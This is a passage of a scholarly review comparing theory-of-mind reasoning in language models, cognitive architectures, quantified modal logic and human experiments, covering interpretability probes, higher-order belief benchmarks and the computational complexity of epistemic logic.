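A model may state correctly what Sally believes and still act as if she knew where the toy was. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the ability to state others' beliefs literal theory of mind and the ability to act on that understanding functional theory of mind, and notes that models with the first do not always have the second. In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), GPT-4o-mini had to choose actions that fitted characters' beliefs. Its choices followed no consistent pattern, and it did no better with first-order beliefs than with second-order ones. GPT-4o-mini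 is a small model that newer ones have long surpassed, so the result is weak evidence about what current models can do.

According to *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models judged moral responsibility in healthcare cases much as people do but refused to act on that judgement. Developers may have trained the models to avoid penalising patients, so the refusal does not necessarily show a failure to connect belief with action.

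### Looking inside the models

Several groups have studied how models arrive at their answers. One method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information from a model's internal activity. Wentao Zhu and colleagues used probes on two 7-billion-parameter models and could decode what a character believed separately from what the reader knew to be true.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Steele and colleagues also changed the model's internal activity and measured the effect. They gave the model texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Then they copied a small part of its activity while processing one text into its processing of another.

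1. One part carried the colour. Copying it from a text about a different colour changed the answer to that colour. The part they found using questions about Anna's belief had nearly as much control over answers about the real cup, so it stored a colour without marking it as believed or real.
2. Another part, at the end of the question, selected which colour to report. Copying this part from a text about a belief made the model report Anna's belief instead of the truth. It did so in every case and never brought in the other text's colour.
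3. Removing this second part from a model called OLMo-2 reduced its accuracy on questions about beliefs from 96% to zero.

An ACT-R modeller might build something similar by hand, with a shared format for contents and rules that check who holds each belief. Here the arrangement developed in training, which supports the defenders' claim that nobody has to design a format for beliefs. It also partly supports the logicists, because the model needed an internal mechanism to distinguish belief from reality.

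For second-order beliefs, Steele and colleagues found that the model used the same store for the colour but a new selection mechanism. Each finding comes from only one model. If other models work the same way, they may need to learn a separate mechanism for each level of nesting. A logic, by contrast, needs only one belief operator, which can be applied repeatedly without limit.

The errors that You and colleagues studied in two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, would fit this explanation. On fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were correct answers to a question with fewer levels. On second-order questions, most wrong answers were the last person's actual belief. For example, if a model was asked where Ann thinks Ben thinks the key is and got it wrong, it would usually answer with where Ben actually thinks it is.

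You et al. also hid individual paragraphs of the story from the models. When a model had answered correctly, hiding the paragraph with the decisive event made the correct answer more than 100,000 times less likely. When a model had instead given the answer to a shallower question, the paragraph that settled that question usually mattered most. The models were using evidence from the story, but often for the wrong person's point of view.

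### What a correct answer can prove

A logicist can point out that a large enough table of stored answers would also pass any fixed test. Bello and Bringsjord reject the inference that two languages are equally expressive because programs written in them behave alike. By the same reasoning, a network's agreement with a theorem prover does not show that the two are equally expressive. This is a practical problem, since a model can answer most of the Hi-ToM questions without separating all the levels of belief. Asking the model for its reasons does not settle the matter either, because, as Wu and Dreher note, its explanation need not reflect the information that produced its answer.

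Defenders can reply that this standard would exclude people. Psychologists credit a four-year-old with understanding false belief because of where she points, without evidence that her brain contains formulas of quantified modal logic. A table of answers also fails on any story that isn't in it. If a model keeps giving the right answers to new stories, its internal states must differ between stories that call for different answers.

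The defenders are right that a model's reliable behaviour on new cases is evidence that it draws a distinction. It is weaker evidence that the model can state the distinction as a separate thought and combine it with others, as a language can. A logicist who rejected all behavioural evidence would also lose an argument against cognitive architectures, because the architectures' failures on behavioural tests would no longer be evidence about their expressiveness.

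A fairer test would use pairs of stories that differ only in the scope of "some". In both stories, Ann knows that some colleague took the key, but she knows which colleague in only one of them. The model would predict whether she asks who did it. Harder versions would involve Ben's beliefs about what Ann knows and add a duty to tell Cara. Current models would probably pass the simplest version, but their second-order scores on HopToM give less reason for confidence about the harder ones. Researchers could then intervene in the model, as Steele and colleagues did, to test whether one mechanism handles "some" in all these settings.

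### Dividing the work

Some researchers combine language models with explicit structures. In *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture*, Sun (2025) argues that language models capture human intuition, which is quick, relies on patterns and does not require step-by-step control. His evidence includes a false-belief experiment by Sean Trott and colleagues in which a model answered correctly 74.5% of the time and people 82.7%. He thinks a complete mind also needs explicit symbolic processes, partly because educated people can reason with rigorous logic.

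*Enhancing Computational Cognitive Architectures with LLMs* (Sun, 2025) applies this division to CLARION, whose implicit level used small neural networks that could hold only limited knowledge. The system also could not converse in ordinary language. Language models can supply both the knowledge and the language. Sun also wants the two levels to work back and forth, as in an earlier account of creative problem solving he wrote with Sébastien Hélie. The explicit level gathers information, the implicit level generates a possible solution, and the explicit level checks it and sends it back if it is inadequate.

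In the museum example, the language model might suggest that Ben should have warned Cara, and the explicit level would check whether he knew of her mistake. This check would work well for excuses if the explicit level could represent what Ben knew. But CLARION's associative rules cannot represent "every" as part of what Cara believes. If the explicit level keeps that format, it will have to check thoughts that the language model can express but the explicit level cannot.

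*BeliefNest* (Sagara, Terao and Iwahashi, 2025) divides the work differently by having a program track what each character believes, so the language model does not have to work it out. The system is built in the video game Minecraft. Each character has a copy of the world as that character believes it to be, and a copy can contain further copies for what one character thinks another believes. When a character sees something, the program updates her copy and leaves whatever she cannot see unchanged. GPT-4o then receives a description of the relevant copy and writes code for the character's next action.

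Sagara and colleagues tested three versions of the Sally and Anne story, with a diamond in place of the toy. When Sally had not seen the diamond being moved, an observer in the game correctly predicted that she would open the old box. When she had seen the move and the observer knew this, the observer correctly predicted that she would open the new box. In the third version, Sally saw the move but the observer did not know this, so the observer rightly expected her to open the old box.

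Sagara and colleagues also report success on a second-order story about an ice-cream van. John and Mary both hear that the van will stay at place A. Each later learns separately that it is going to place B, but John does not know that Mary has been told. John should therefore expect Mary to go to A. The researchers give B as the system's answer and call it correct, although their explanation supports A. Either the paper contains a slip or the system failed. They give no success rates for either story, so the experiments show little about the system's reliability.

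BeliefNest also inherits a difficulty from simulation, because a definite Minecraft world cannot leave open which colleague took the key.

The best measured results come from HopTrace, which You and colleagues built alongside their test. A language model reads the story once and lists its events, noting who witnessed each one and who knew that others had witnessed it. An ordinary program then finds the latest event that settles each level of the question. Compared with step-by-step prompting, HopTrace raised the average score on the prose stories from 39.3% to 70.3% at the fourth order and from 34.8% to 81.0% at the fifth. With extended reasoning, it reached 83.2% and 85.8%. The test suits the method because the researchers designed both around such events. On Hi-ToM, which others designed, the gain was smaller, from 73.3% to 84.9%.

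When You and colleagues replaced the models' lists with correct ones for 90 questions, the program's score rose from 73.1% to 100%, so its mistakes on those questions had come from how the models read the stories. In another experiment, they reduced the record of who knew about whom to a plain set of witnesses, and average accuracy fell by 23.5 percentage points. A plain set cannot distinguish "Ann saw Ben watching" from "Ben saw Ann watching". The drop illustrates the logicists' point about expressiveness, though it applies to a program that depends on the list and not necessarily to a language model working alone.

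Weizhi Tang and Vaishak Belle made greater use of logic in a 2024 system called ToM-LM. A language model translates a problem into a logic that represents knowledge and how it changes, and a separate program checks whether the statement in question is true. That logic has no quantifiers, so it can express "some colleague" only by listing the colleagues.

A richer logic would make the translation harder. The language model would have to infer from context whether "Ann thinks a colleague took the key" means that she suspects someone in particular. If the inference were wrong, the theorem prover would draw valid conclusions about a belief that Ann does not have.

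## How deeply people reason about one another's minds

A cognitive architecture is a theory of the human mind, so its formats have to be exactly as expressive as human thought. The logicists' program ShadowProver can work through false-belief tasks at any level of nesting, which is far more than the theory needs if people lose track after two or three levels. But a mind that is poor at nesting beliefs could still need a rich format for a single belief, one that can express descriptions, "some" and "not".

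### How many levels people can follow

Many claims about how deeply people reason about one another's minds go back to a 1998 experiment by Peter Kinderman, Robin Dunbar and Richard Bentall. They gave 77 undergraduates five short stories and had them choose between pairs of statements, some about facts and others about what one character thought or wanted another to think. According to *The lazy mindreader* (van Duijn, 2016), errors about the characters' minds rose steeply at the fifth order, while errors about facts did not, even when the students had to remember several facts at once. This difference suggested a limit on nesting mental states, in addition to any limit on memory.

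Results in this field are easy to misread because many psychologists count the participant's own thought as the first level. Dunbar (2008), in *Mind the Gap; or Why Humans Are Not Just Great Apes*, puts the normal adult limit at the fifth order, or the fourth if only the characters' thoughts count. By the second count, his figures put the limit at or below the fourth order for about two-thirds of adults, and at or below the fifth for three-quarters.

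Dunbar illustrates the limit with *Othello*. The audience has to understand that Iago wants Othello to imagine that Desdemona loves Cassio, which makes three levels. Dunbar counts a fourth because Iago also persuades Othello that Cassio loves her back. But this only gives Othello a second belief, about Cassio's feelings, that isn't nested inside the first.

In *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks*, O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues (2015) found the same fault in the test that Kinderman's group had introduced. In an updated version, 13 of the 50 questions about minds joined several shallow thoughts with "and" or "but" instead of nesting them. Another seven couldn't be answered from the story. The questions about minds also had more complicated grammar than the questions about facts. Some of these faults make the test too easy and others too hard,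 so the steep rise in errors could have several causes.

O'Grady and colleagues wrote four new stories, each with seven levels, and filmed each story twice, once with actors and once with a single person telling it. They tested 66 students in Edinburgh, who watched one version of a story and then had to choose which of two continuations fitted it. The students were right about 90% of the time and did no worse at the seventh level than at the first. They did well at every level in both formats, so acting out the stories did not let them follow more levels. The format did have smaller effects. When someone told the story, students did somewhat worse on questions about minds than on matched questions about things such as possession. The hardest combination was an acted story followed by a spoken question.

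Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023) argue in *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?* that the students did not have to work through all seven levels, which would make the lack of any decline less remarkable. Wilson and colleagues took a nine-level question from another test, about what Frank realised that Betty wanted Brian to think and so on, and made 16 shorter versions by removing levels from either end. Fourteen of these had the same answer as the full question.

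By their analysis, more than half of the questions in that test and in O'Grady's have weaknesses of this kind. One of O'Grady's items asks students to choose between "Stephen knows" and "Stephen doesn't know" that Elaine knows how Bernard feels. If Stephen knows this, he also knows how Bernard feels, so a student who checked only whether Stephen knows how Bernard feels would still choose correctly.

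Wilson and colleagues wrote stories in which most shortcuts lead to a wrong answer. In one, Peter leaves his drawing in a box in the garden and goes indoors. Mary hides it behind a bush, and the wind blows it under the car while her back is turned. It later ends up in the house, where it moves again. The question is where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks the drawing is. The answer changes at each step as the reader works backwards from Gran.

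| Whose view | Where the drawing is | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Gran's | Mum's study | She suggested it and did not see Mary choose another place |
| Dad's idea of Gran's view | the kitchen | He told Mary to take it there, and Gran went with her |
| Mum's idea of the above | under the car | She went to answer the door before Dad spoke |
| Mary's idea of the above | behind the bush | She did not see the wind move it |
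| Peter's idea of the above | in the box | He left before any of this happened |

In the first experiment, 66 people answered fifth-order questions about two older stories and two new ones. They got 80% right on the older stories and 17% on the new ones. Each question had seven possible answers, so guessing would have produced 14%. A second group scored 15% on the new stories. A third group scored 45% with the offer of a £10 bonus, encouragement to use pen and paper, and easier questions leading up to the hard one. Even with this help, a majority answered correctly for both stories only on first- and second-order questions.

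Scores on the new stories depend on more than nesting. The new stories have more characters than the old ones, and one is much longer. Adults also made mistakes on second-order questions, which many five- and six-year-olds can answer in simpler stories, so part of the difficulty is following the plot. But the participants could reread the stories while they answered, so forgetting does not explain the low scores. *Theory of Mind Development in Adolescence and Early Adulthood* likewise reports lower scores at the third to fifth levels than at the first two, and better scores among people with better working memory. Possible shortcuts also complicate the claim in Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, since the adults may have used them too.

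### Steps ahead in games and conversation

Economists have measured how deeply people reason about one another in games where each player's best move depends on what the others will do. In the "beauty contest", everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, their average will be about 50, so the best choice is 33. If the others all work this out and choose 33, the best choice is 22, and so on towards 0. Starting from 50, a player needs ten steps of this reasoning to get below 1. Wilson and colleagues, who start from 100, count twelve.

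They report that most players choose a number between 20 and 35 when they play only once, which corresponds to about one or two steps of reasoning. They also cite 2004 work by Colin Camerer and colleagues, in which groups averaged four or five steps only in exceptional circumstances, such as when players had strong analytic skills or could win a lot of money.

A player who chooses 22 may be able to think further. If she expects everyone else to choose 33, 22 is her best choice, even if she can follow the argument all the way to 0. She may also be predicting what the others will do without representing their thoughts. When the same people play repeatedly, their choices fall towards 0, because each player can take the last round's result as given and reason one or two steps from there. People can therefore reach the outcome of deep reasoning without forming deeply nested thoughts about one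 another.

Conversation provides a stronger theoretical reason to expect people to reason about one another's minds in great depth. On the philosopher Paul Grice's analysis, a speaker intends her listener to recognise that she intends to tell him something, so even "mind the step" involves several nested mental states. Some researchers deny that ordinary talk requires this nesting. Others think a specialised mechanism handles it, or that people's general ability to reason about minds is good enough. The results of Wilson and colleagues count against a powerful general ability. A specialised mechanism could still exist, but if people could use it only in conversation, it would not explain how they judge whether Ben ought to have warned Cara.

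Shallow nesting makes the logicists' unlimited stack of belief operators less valuable as a theory of people, but does not refute it, because a format may allow any depth while limited memory restricts its use. English grammar, for example, sets no limit on embedding clauses within clauses, yet speakers rarely go beyond one level. The better scores with pen and paper fit this explanation. ACT-R could similarly explain the errors as failures to retrieve a chunk, though modellers would still have to derive the observed error rates. A simulator would need a limit on how many imagined worlds it can keep separate.

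These results do not remove the need for quantifiers, because test sentence (c), which distinguishes knowing that some colleague took the key from knowing which one, has only one level. Sentence (d) has three levels (Ann's belief, Ben's knowledge and Cara's belief). Wilson and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the number of levels rose, but (d) is easier than its structure suggests because, in the situation it describes, Ann, Ben and the reader all know that a visitor is still inside, and only Cara's view differs.

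### What people can put inside a belief

A child who keeps a separate record of what Ben believes may still record it in too little detail. Psychologists can test this with an object that has two identities, such as an eraser that looks like a die. Suppose Ben has seen the eraser on a table but never touched it, so he thinks it is a die. If he now wants an eraser, a child who knows what the object really is has to realise that he won't look for one on the table, even though he knows the object is there. Apperly and Butterfill (2009), in *Do Humans Have Two Systems to Track Beliefs and Belief-like States?*, report that children do not succeed on tasks in which a belief covers only some of an object's features until they are five or six, a year or two after they pass the standard false-belief task.

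The delay may come from the difficulty of the tests, since Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues found in 2015 that the two abilities appeared together when the tests were simpler. Either way, children handle the distinction behind the substitution proof by about the time they start school. A system that recorded only "Ben knows where object 17 is" would wrongly predict that he would go to the table for an eraser. This supports the logicists' demand for intensional contexts, but not their particular notation, since McCarthy's concepts or two separate symbols in ACT-R could also distinguish the die from the eraser.

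The evidence on negated states is more limited. O'Grady's students could usually tell "Stephen knows" from "Stephen doesn't know", even when what Stephen might know included Bernard's feeling that Elaine "doesn't know him well enough". But that item did not test whether they noticed where the "not" belonged. An experiment to test this would have to contrast someone who lacks the belief that the toy has moved with someone who believes that it has not.

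None of the experiments on depth of reasoning test the use of quantifiers such as "some" or "every". In the garden story, each person has a view about one drawing and one place, so even the fifth-order question doesn't need quantifiers. The best evidence on quantifiers comes from ordinary speech. Remarks such as "Ask Ann, she knows who did it" show that adults can attribute knowledge of who did something without knowing it themselves.

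We cannot tell from speech alone when children learn to do this, how often adults confuse the two halves of sentence (c), or whether adults make more mistakes when Ann's knowledge is part of what Ben believes. The logicists' psychological claim depends heavily on such measurements, which could be made by testing people with the same paired stories about Ann that would test language models.

### A fast system and a slow one

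Infants appear to pass some versions of the false-belief task long before age three. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon showed 15-month-olds a slice of watermelon going into a green box while an actor watched, then moving to a yellow box while her view was blocked. The infants looked longer when she reached into the yellow box than when she reached into the green one, as if her reaching into the yellow box surprised them. Some psychologists conclude that infants understand false beliefs. Others, including Josef Perner, reply that infants could be following a rule such as "people look for things where they last saw them".

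Apperly and Butterfill disagree with both sides and compare the puzzle to one about numbers. At 14 months, infants who see three objects go into a box are likely to search it three times, but those who see four go in tend to search only once. Adults who have to judge quickly, without counting, can also give exact answers only up to three or four. Many psychologists infer that a fast system for small numbers persists alongside the slower skill of counting. This limit helps them tell when someone is using the fast system.

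Apperly and Butterfill propose a similar division for beliefs. The fast system tracks what an agent has registered. An agent registers an object at a place by encountering it there, and the registration lasts until she encounters it somewhere else. With a rule that people reach for objects where they have registered them, the system can predict that the actor will go to the green box without representing any belief. The slow system develops later, takes more effort, and can attribute to someone else any belief that the reasoner could hold herself.

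A registration connects a person, an object and a place. It doesn't include a description of the object, so the fast system should fail when someone is mistaken about what an object is. Jason Low and Joseph Watts reported such a failure in 2013. Adults moved their eyes in anticipation of what a person would do if he was wrong about an object's location, but not if he was wrong about its identity. When asked directly, they could predict his action in both cases.

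Other findings have held up less well. The reaction times in the ball-detection experiment offer little support for a fast system, because Phillips and colleagues (2015) traced them to the timing of an attention check. In 2018 Louisa Kulke and colleagues tried to repeat four influential eye-movement studies, and only one reliably produced the original result. These failures weaken the case for a fast system but do not show that people lack one. Nor do they support the view that infants fully understand belief, which rests on much the same kind of evidence.

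If people have two systems, the dispute about expressiveness mainly concerns the slow one. ACT-R or Soar could easily store a registration, which has only three parts. The slow system gives the logicists a stronger argument. Adults can think that every visitor has left, or that some colleague took the key. If they can attribute to others whatever they can think themselves, they must be able to represent such thoughts as the content of someone else's belief. Apperly and Butterfill treat this flexibility as a basic feature of adult competence and do not measure its range, so the argument rests on a plausible assumption. The assumption also fits simulation theory, in which people represent others' thoughts in the same format as their own.

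### Choosing which thought to attribute

Someone who can represent many possible beliefs still has to decide which of them another person holds. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026), in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, argue that psychologists have studied which concepts people possess (competence) and neglected how people use those concepts to reach a particular answer (performance). Their main example is the original false-belief story, in which Maxi's mother moves his chocolate from the blue cupboard to the green one while he is outside. Nearly everyone over the age of five says he will look in the blue cupboard.

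Yet Maxi might know that his mother prefers to keep food in the green cupboard, or he might have agreed with her that she would move the food there. The concept of belief does not exclude these possibilities. People ignore them because they understand how such stories work, but everyday situations rarely have one correct answer as these stories do.

Apperly and colleagues give two reasons for the difficulty. An observer sees only a few of a person's actions, and many beliefs would fit them. People are also not fully rational, so when someone's choices conflict, the observer has to decide which was a mistake. The researchers propose that observers think of a few beliefs the person might plausibly hold and select one that others, including that person, would accept as appropriate. Observers learn what others find plausible through contact with them, and can then use that knowledge on their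 own. This would explain why adults who all have the concept of belief still differ in how well they understand others.

However, agreement is a questionable standard of success. Everyone in an office may agree that a shy coworker is hostile and be wrong about him. Apperly and colleagues partly avoid this problem by counting his own view too, but he may be outvoted or may misunderstand himself. His later behaviour could also show that the shared view was mistaken.

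Moral judgements depend heavily on which explanations for an action come to mind. Suppose Cara wrongly believes that a visitor has left, and Ben goes home without telling her that the visitor is still inside. He may not have known of her mistake, he may have forgotten to tell her, or he may have resented her. Apperly and colleagues point out that background assumptions that work well for prediction may work less well for assigning blame. Whether Ben is forgetful or resentful may not matter for predicting whether he will warn Cara tomorrow, but it does matter for deciding how much to blame him.

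In most of the designed systems, a modeller does much of this work in advance, for instance by choosing which combinations of belief and desire a probabilistic model will include. Language models can generate candidates themselves because they are trained on text in which people explain one another's behaviour, but these may not be the candidates people would choose.

Ben might say that he thought somebody else had already warned Cara. To represent this excuse, a system has to place "somebody" inside Ben's belief, because he may not have had a particular person in mind. Quantified modal logic can express this, but it does not help a reasoner judging Ben to think of the excuse. A system that is good at thinking of likely excuses would still misrepresent this one if its format required it to name a particular person.

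## Whether so rich a logic can be run

When Ben says he thought somebody else had already warned Cara, his listeners have a few seconds to decide whether to accept the excuse. A reasoner that uses a quantified modal logic may need far longer to work out what follows from Ben's statement.

### Searches that may never end

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no procedure can always determine whether a conclusion follows from a set of first-order premises. A program that tries every possible proof will eventually find one if the conclusion follows, but it may search forever if the conclusion doesn't. Suppose Ann sent a message, and every message gets a later reply, which is itself a message. A simple program asked whether Cara wrote any of these messages could derive a reply, a reply to that reply, and so on without end. A good prover can detect this loop, but no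 prover can detect every such loop.

Quantified modal logic contains first-order logic, so no program can settle every question in it either. A program can always settle a first-order question if every predicate describes just one thing at a time, as "x has left" does. Saul Kripke proved in 1962 that this is no longer true once modal operators such as "possibly" are added. An operator can turn two simple descriptions into a relation, as "possibly x has left and y is hiding" does with x and y. A modeller can make the questions solvable again by listing everyone in the story, but then cannot represent that Ann has not heard of her new colleague Gus.

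Moral questions often require a program to show that something does not follow. In their formal version of double effect, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord count a bad effect as unintended if the premises do not prove that the agent intends it. Since no search can always rule out such a proof, a program that stops too early may classify an intended harm as unintended. Their counterfactual rule has a similar problem because it requires consistent premises. According to *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*, the program searches for a contradiction until a time limit and treats the premises as consistent if it finds none. Whether it accepts "I would have warned you if I had known" could therefore depend on how long it runs.

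### Which features make other minds hard to reason about

Propositional logics of knowledge, which have no quantifiers, are decidable, meaning a program can always reach an answer. But Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses showed that with two or more agents, checking whether statements about knowledge are consistent is PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. All known methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

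The possibilities multiply quickly, even in a simple example. Suppose each person thinks the key is in the drawer, thinks it is not, or has no opinion, and attributes one of these attitudes to each of the others. The table gives the number of possible combinations.

| People | Opinions about the key | Plus opinions about others' opinions | Plus a third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 81 | 729 |
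| 3 | 27 | 19,683 | about 10 billion |
| 5 | 243 | about 850 billion | a number with 51 digits |

A reasoner need not examine all of these, because the story rules most of them out. In *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind*, van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2016) studied what makes such problems hard. In their model, an observer knows the initial situation, watches a series of actions and then has to judge a statement about someone's beliefs. They used dynamic epistemic logic, a propositional logic in which each action changes a set of possible worlds, and proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard.

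They then asked whether it becomes manageable when particular features stay small: the numbers of agents, facts and actions, the number of events that each action might have been, the complexity of the conditions for those events, the length of the statement, and its order of nesting. Such restrictions can make a great difference. For example, finding a short route through many cities is hard in general but easy if nearly all the cities lie on a circle.

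Limiting how deeply beliefs can be nested does not make such a logic easy to run. Suppose Ann hears locks click but cannot tell whether each one has opened or closed. Every click doubles the number of possible worlds, so forty clicks produce more than a trillion. Later events can test conditions such as "lock 1 is open or lock 5 is closed". Working out whether Ann considers it possible that all the conditions hold then amounts to solving a general logic puzzle, even though the question involves only her own beliefs.

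Van de Pol and colleagues found that the problem is manageable when there are few actions and few possibilities for each. With three possibilities per action, five actions multiply the number of worlds by at most 243, but twenty can multiply it by about 3.5 billion. They left 14 of the 128 combinations of features unresolved. Bolander and Lequen settled these in *Parameterized Complexity of Dynamic Belief Updates* (2022) and found that only two of the 14 make the problem manageable.

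Bolander and Lequen also describe a case in which deep nesting takes little computation. Two generals in separate camps have to agree on an attack at dawn, but their only messenger may be captured. After the first message arrives, the second general knows the plan. After the reply arrives, the first general knows that the second knows. Each further message adds another level of knowledge but only one more possible world, so twenty messages produce twenty levels and only 22 worlds.

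*Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2018) concludes that the number of levels of nested belief is not a source of intractability. People still find deep nesting hard, so their errors need another explanation, such as limited memory. In the garden story about Peter's drawing, the questions with more levels also depend on more events that someone missed, so the story cannot separate the effects of the two. An experiment could do so by varying the number of missed events while keeping the number of levels the same.

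These results apply to any method of solving the problem, so a simulator or a probabilistic program would face the same difficulty if it had to answer every such question exactly. Van de Pol and colleagues point out that intractable models are common in research on vision, planning and language. They suggest that such a model may be on the right track but too general, because it includes problems that people cannot solve either.

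### Believing everything that follows

The rule that an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs produces what philosophers call logical omniscience. Under this rule, anyone who believed the axioms of arithmetic would believe all their theorems. Possible-worlds models have the same result, because whatever follows from a statement is true in every world where the statement is true.

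Omniscience means that an agent in this calculus can never truthfully say that he failed to draw a conclusion from what he knew. People understand that excuse, though it may be a poor one. Suppose Ben knows that only visitors hang coats by the door and that they always collect them when they leave. He sees a coat there and hears Cara remark that every visitor has gone. He knows enough to work out that she is wrong, but he is thinking about his train and does not make the connection. The calculus has a similar rule for knowledge, so it implies that he knows of her mistake and, by the standard in test sentence (d), ought to warn her.

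*Counterfactual Conditionals* concedes that humans do not reason like this, but argues that the rules better fit more deliberate agents, such as organisations and nations. However, organisations often fail to combine what their departments know, and moral reasoning usually concerns individuals.

Peveler and colleagues mention a possible repair, a rule that an agent believes only what it can prove in fewer than k steps. The modeller must choose k, and the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty, since adding up a long shopping bill takes many easy steps while a chess problem may depend on finding one surprising move. The rule must also stop the agent from using each conclusion as a new premise with a fresh allowance of steps, or the agent would eventually believe everything it can prove.

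Logicians have proposed several other repairs:

- Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern require an agent to be aware of a statement before she can explicitly believe it. Ben can then fail to believe that Cara is wrong because the thought has not occurred to him. But the modeller has to specify what each person is aware of, and the logic does not predict it.
- Jaakko Hintikka allowed "impossible" worlds in which the laws of logic can fail. Agents can then miss a consequence, but without further restrictions they can also miss the most obvious ones, such as "the key is in the drawer" from "the key and the stamps are in the drawer".
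- Kurt Konolige gave each agent a stock of sentences and a possibly incomplete set of rules for reasoning with them. The agent still believes everything that those rules yield, and the modeller has to find out which rules a real person uses.

None of these repairs explains why Ben would have noticed Cara's mistake on a quieter evening. An architecture such as ACT-R has an advantage here because its predictions depend on what a person retrieves from memory and how long that takes.

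### Assumptions that people can withdraw

People often rely on defeasible assumptions, which they would give up if they learned more. In 2015 John Licato formalised a deception from the television series *Breaking Bad* in the cognitive event calculus, a close relative of the deontic version. He found that the calculus needed a way to reason with such assumptions.

Walter White, a chemistry teacher who makes illegal drugs, is trapped in the camper van that contains his laboratory. His brother-in-law Hank, a drug enforcement agent, is waiting outside for a warrant. Walter arranges a phone call telling Hank that his wife has been in an accident. Hank rushes to the hospital and Walter escapes. The reasoning behind such a plan might run as follows:

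1. Hank assumes that his wife is safe, because he has no reason to think otherwise.
2. He also assumes that a caller with news of an accident is telling the truth, unless something suggests a lie.
3. After the call, he will give up the first assumption because of the second.
4. He cares more about his wife than about the van, so he will leave.

Walter knows that the call is a lie. A program that used all its information to look for exceptions to step 2 would find the lie and wrongly predict that Hank will stay. It must use only what Walter thinks Hank knows, so the defeasible inference must take place within the beliefs Walter attributes to Hank. Walter can also change his mind about what Hank knows. If he learned that Hank had just spoken to his wife, he would expect the trick to fail.

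Ordinary proof rules cannot reproduce step 3, because in ordinary logic a new premise never cancels an earlier conclusion. The event calculus already supports some defeasible reasoning, so, as Peveler and colleagues note, new information can remove one of an agent's beliefs. But Walter has to predict how Hank will revise his assumptions using the information he has. Licato proposed an extension of the calculus that allows this and discussed what kind of reasoning tool could implement it.

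The extension requires more computation. To use an assumption that holds "unless something suggests a lie", a program has to establish that no reason to suspect a lie follows from the person's beliefs. If those beliefs contain quantifiers, no method can do this in every case. People presumably stop after a brief search and accept that they will sometimes be fooled, as Hank was. A program can also stop early, but it will resemble people only if it checks the same few reasons for doubt before it stops.

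### ShadowProver's method and speed

Logicists answer worries about speed with a working program, ShadowProver. It alternates between applying rules for modal operators and calling a first-order prover, from which it hides modal formulas. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) describes how the program extends this method to nested beliefs. ShadowProver treats each person's beliefs as the premises of a separate problem and runs the same procedure on them, so beliefs about beliefs become problems within problems. It then calls the first-order prover again with the enlarged set of formulas, and gives up when it can add no new ones.

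The published outline assumes that the first-order prover reports failure whenever no proof exists. No prover can always do this, so a working version needs time limits. The program may also keep finding new formulas and never stop. Govindarajulu and colleagues leave it to future work to prove that the algorithm is sound (it proves only what follows from the premises) and complete (it proves everything that follows).

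A theorem in *Learning Ex Nihilo* partly supports relying on a first-order prover. If a computer can always check whether rules have been applied correctly, every inference made with those rules has a first-order counterpart. The theorem does not cover the counterfactual rule, because its consistency condition is not always checkable, and it does not guarantee speed.

The reported times come from three of the group's papers. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used trolley cases with two people in danger on the main track, Peveler and colleagues used the meeting room, and *Counterfactual Conditionals* used small sets of premises.

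| Task | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating what happens in a trolley case | 38 or 39 formulas | 0.6 to 1.1 seconds |
| Checking permission and intentions in both cases | the same | 0.57 seconds in total |
| Checking whether a death is a means to the rescue | the same | 0.49 seconds for the switch, 0.055 for the push |
| Alerting someone who has missed a change of plan | 3 blocks, 2 people, 9 steps | 0.75 seconds on average |
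| Proving a counterfactual | 2 to 15 premises | 2.5 seconds on average |
| Proving an ordinary conditional | the same | 0.17 seconds on average |

These times would be acceptable in a conversation, and the meeting-room figure includes network delays and several calls to the prover and a planning program. Counterfactuals, however, took about 15 times as long as ordinary conditionals. In the worst case, the program has to consider every subset of the premises, which means 32,768 subsets for 15 premises and about 550 billion for 39. *Counterfactual Conditionals* describes the algorithm as quite simple and suggests improving it with hand-built or learned shortcuts.

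Some moral thoughts are hard to derive even in small cases. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program checks whether an act satisfies double effect, but it does this outside the characters' own reasoning, so they may not know the verdict. They concede that it could be hard to derive "Ann knows that Ben knows that Cara's act is permissible", because their definition of "permissible" refers to what the program can prove. People often need such thoughts, as when they ask whether someone knew she was allowed to do what she did.

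Govindarajulu and colleagues do not compare ShadowProver with other programs, because no similar reasoners exist for their calculus. They hope to isolate simpler parts of it for such comparisons. *Solving Quantified Modal Logic Problems by Translation to Classical Logics* (2022) tests other provers, for quantified modal logic, on shared problems. MleanCoP, which works directly in modal logic, proved the most theorems in eight of 12 versions of the logic. As a group, however, provers that first translated the problems into classical logic proved 1.1% more theorems than the direct provers and disproved 45% more conjectures.

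The second figure matters for moral reasoning because disproving a conjecture shows that it does not follow. A program that can do this could sometimes establish that no proof of a harmful intention exists, whereas ShadowProver has to rely on a time limit. But the translated problems were much simpler than the calculus. Each involved one kind of modal operator, without the mixture of agents, times and duties in test sentence (d).

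### Problems of everyday size

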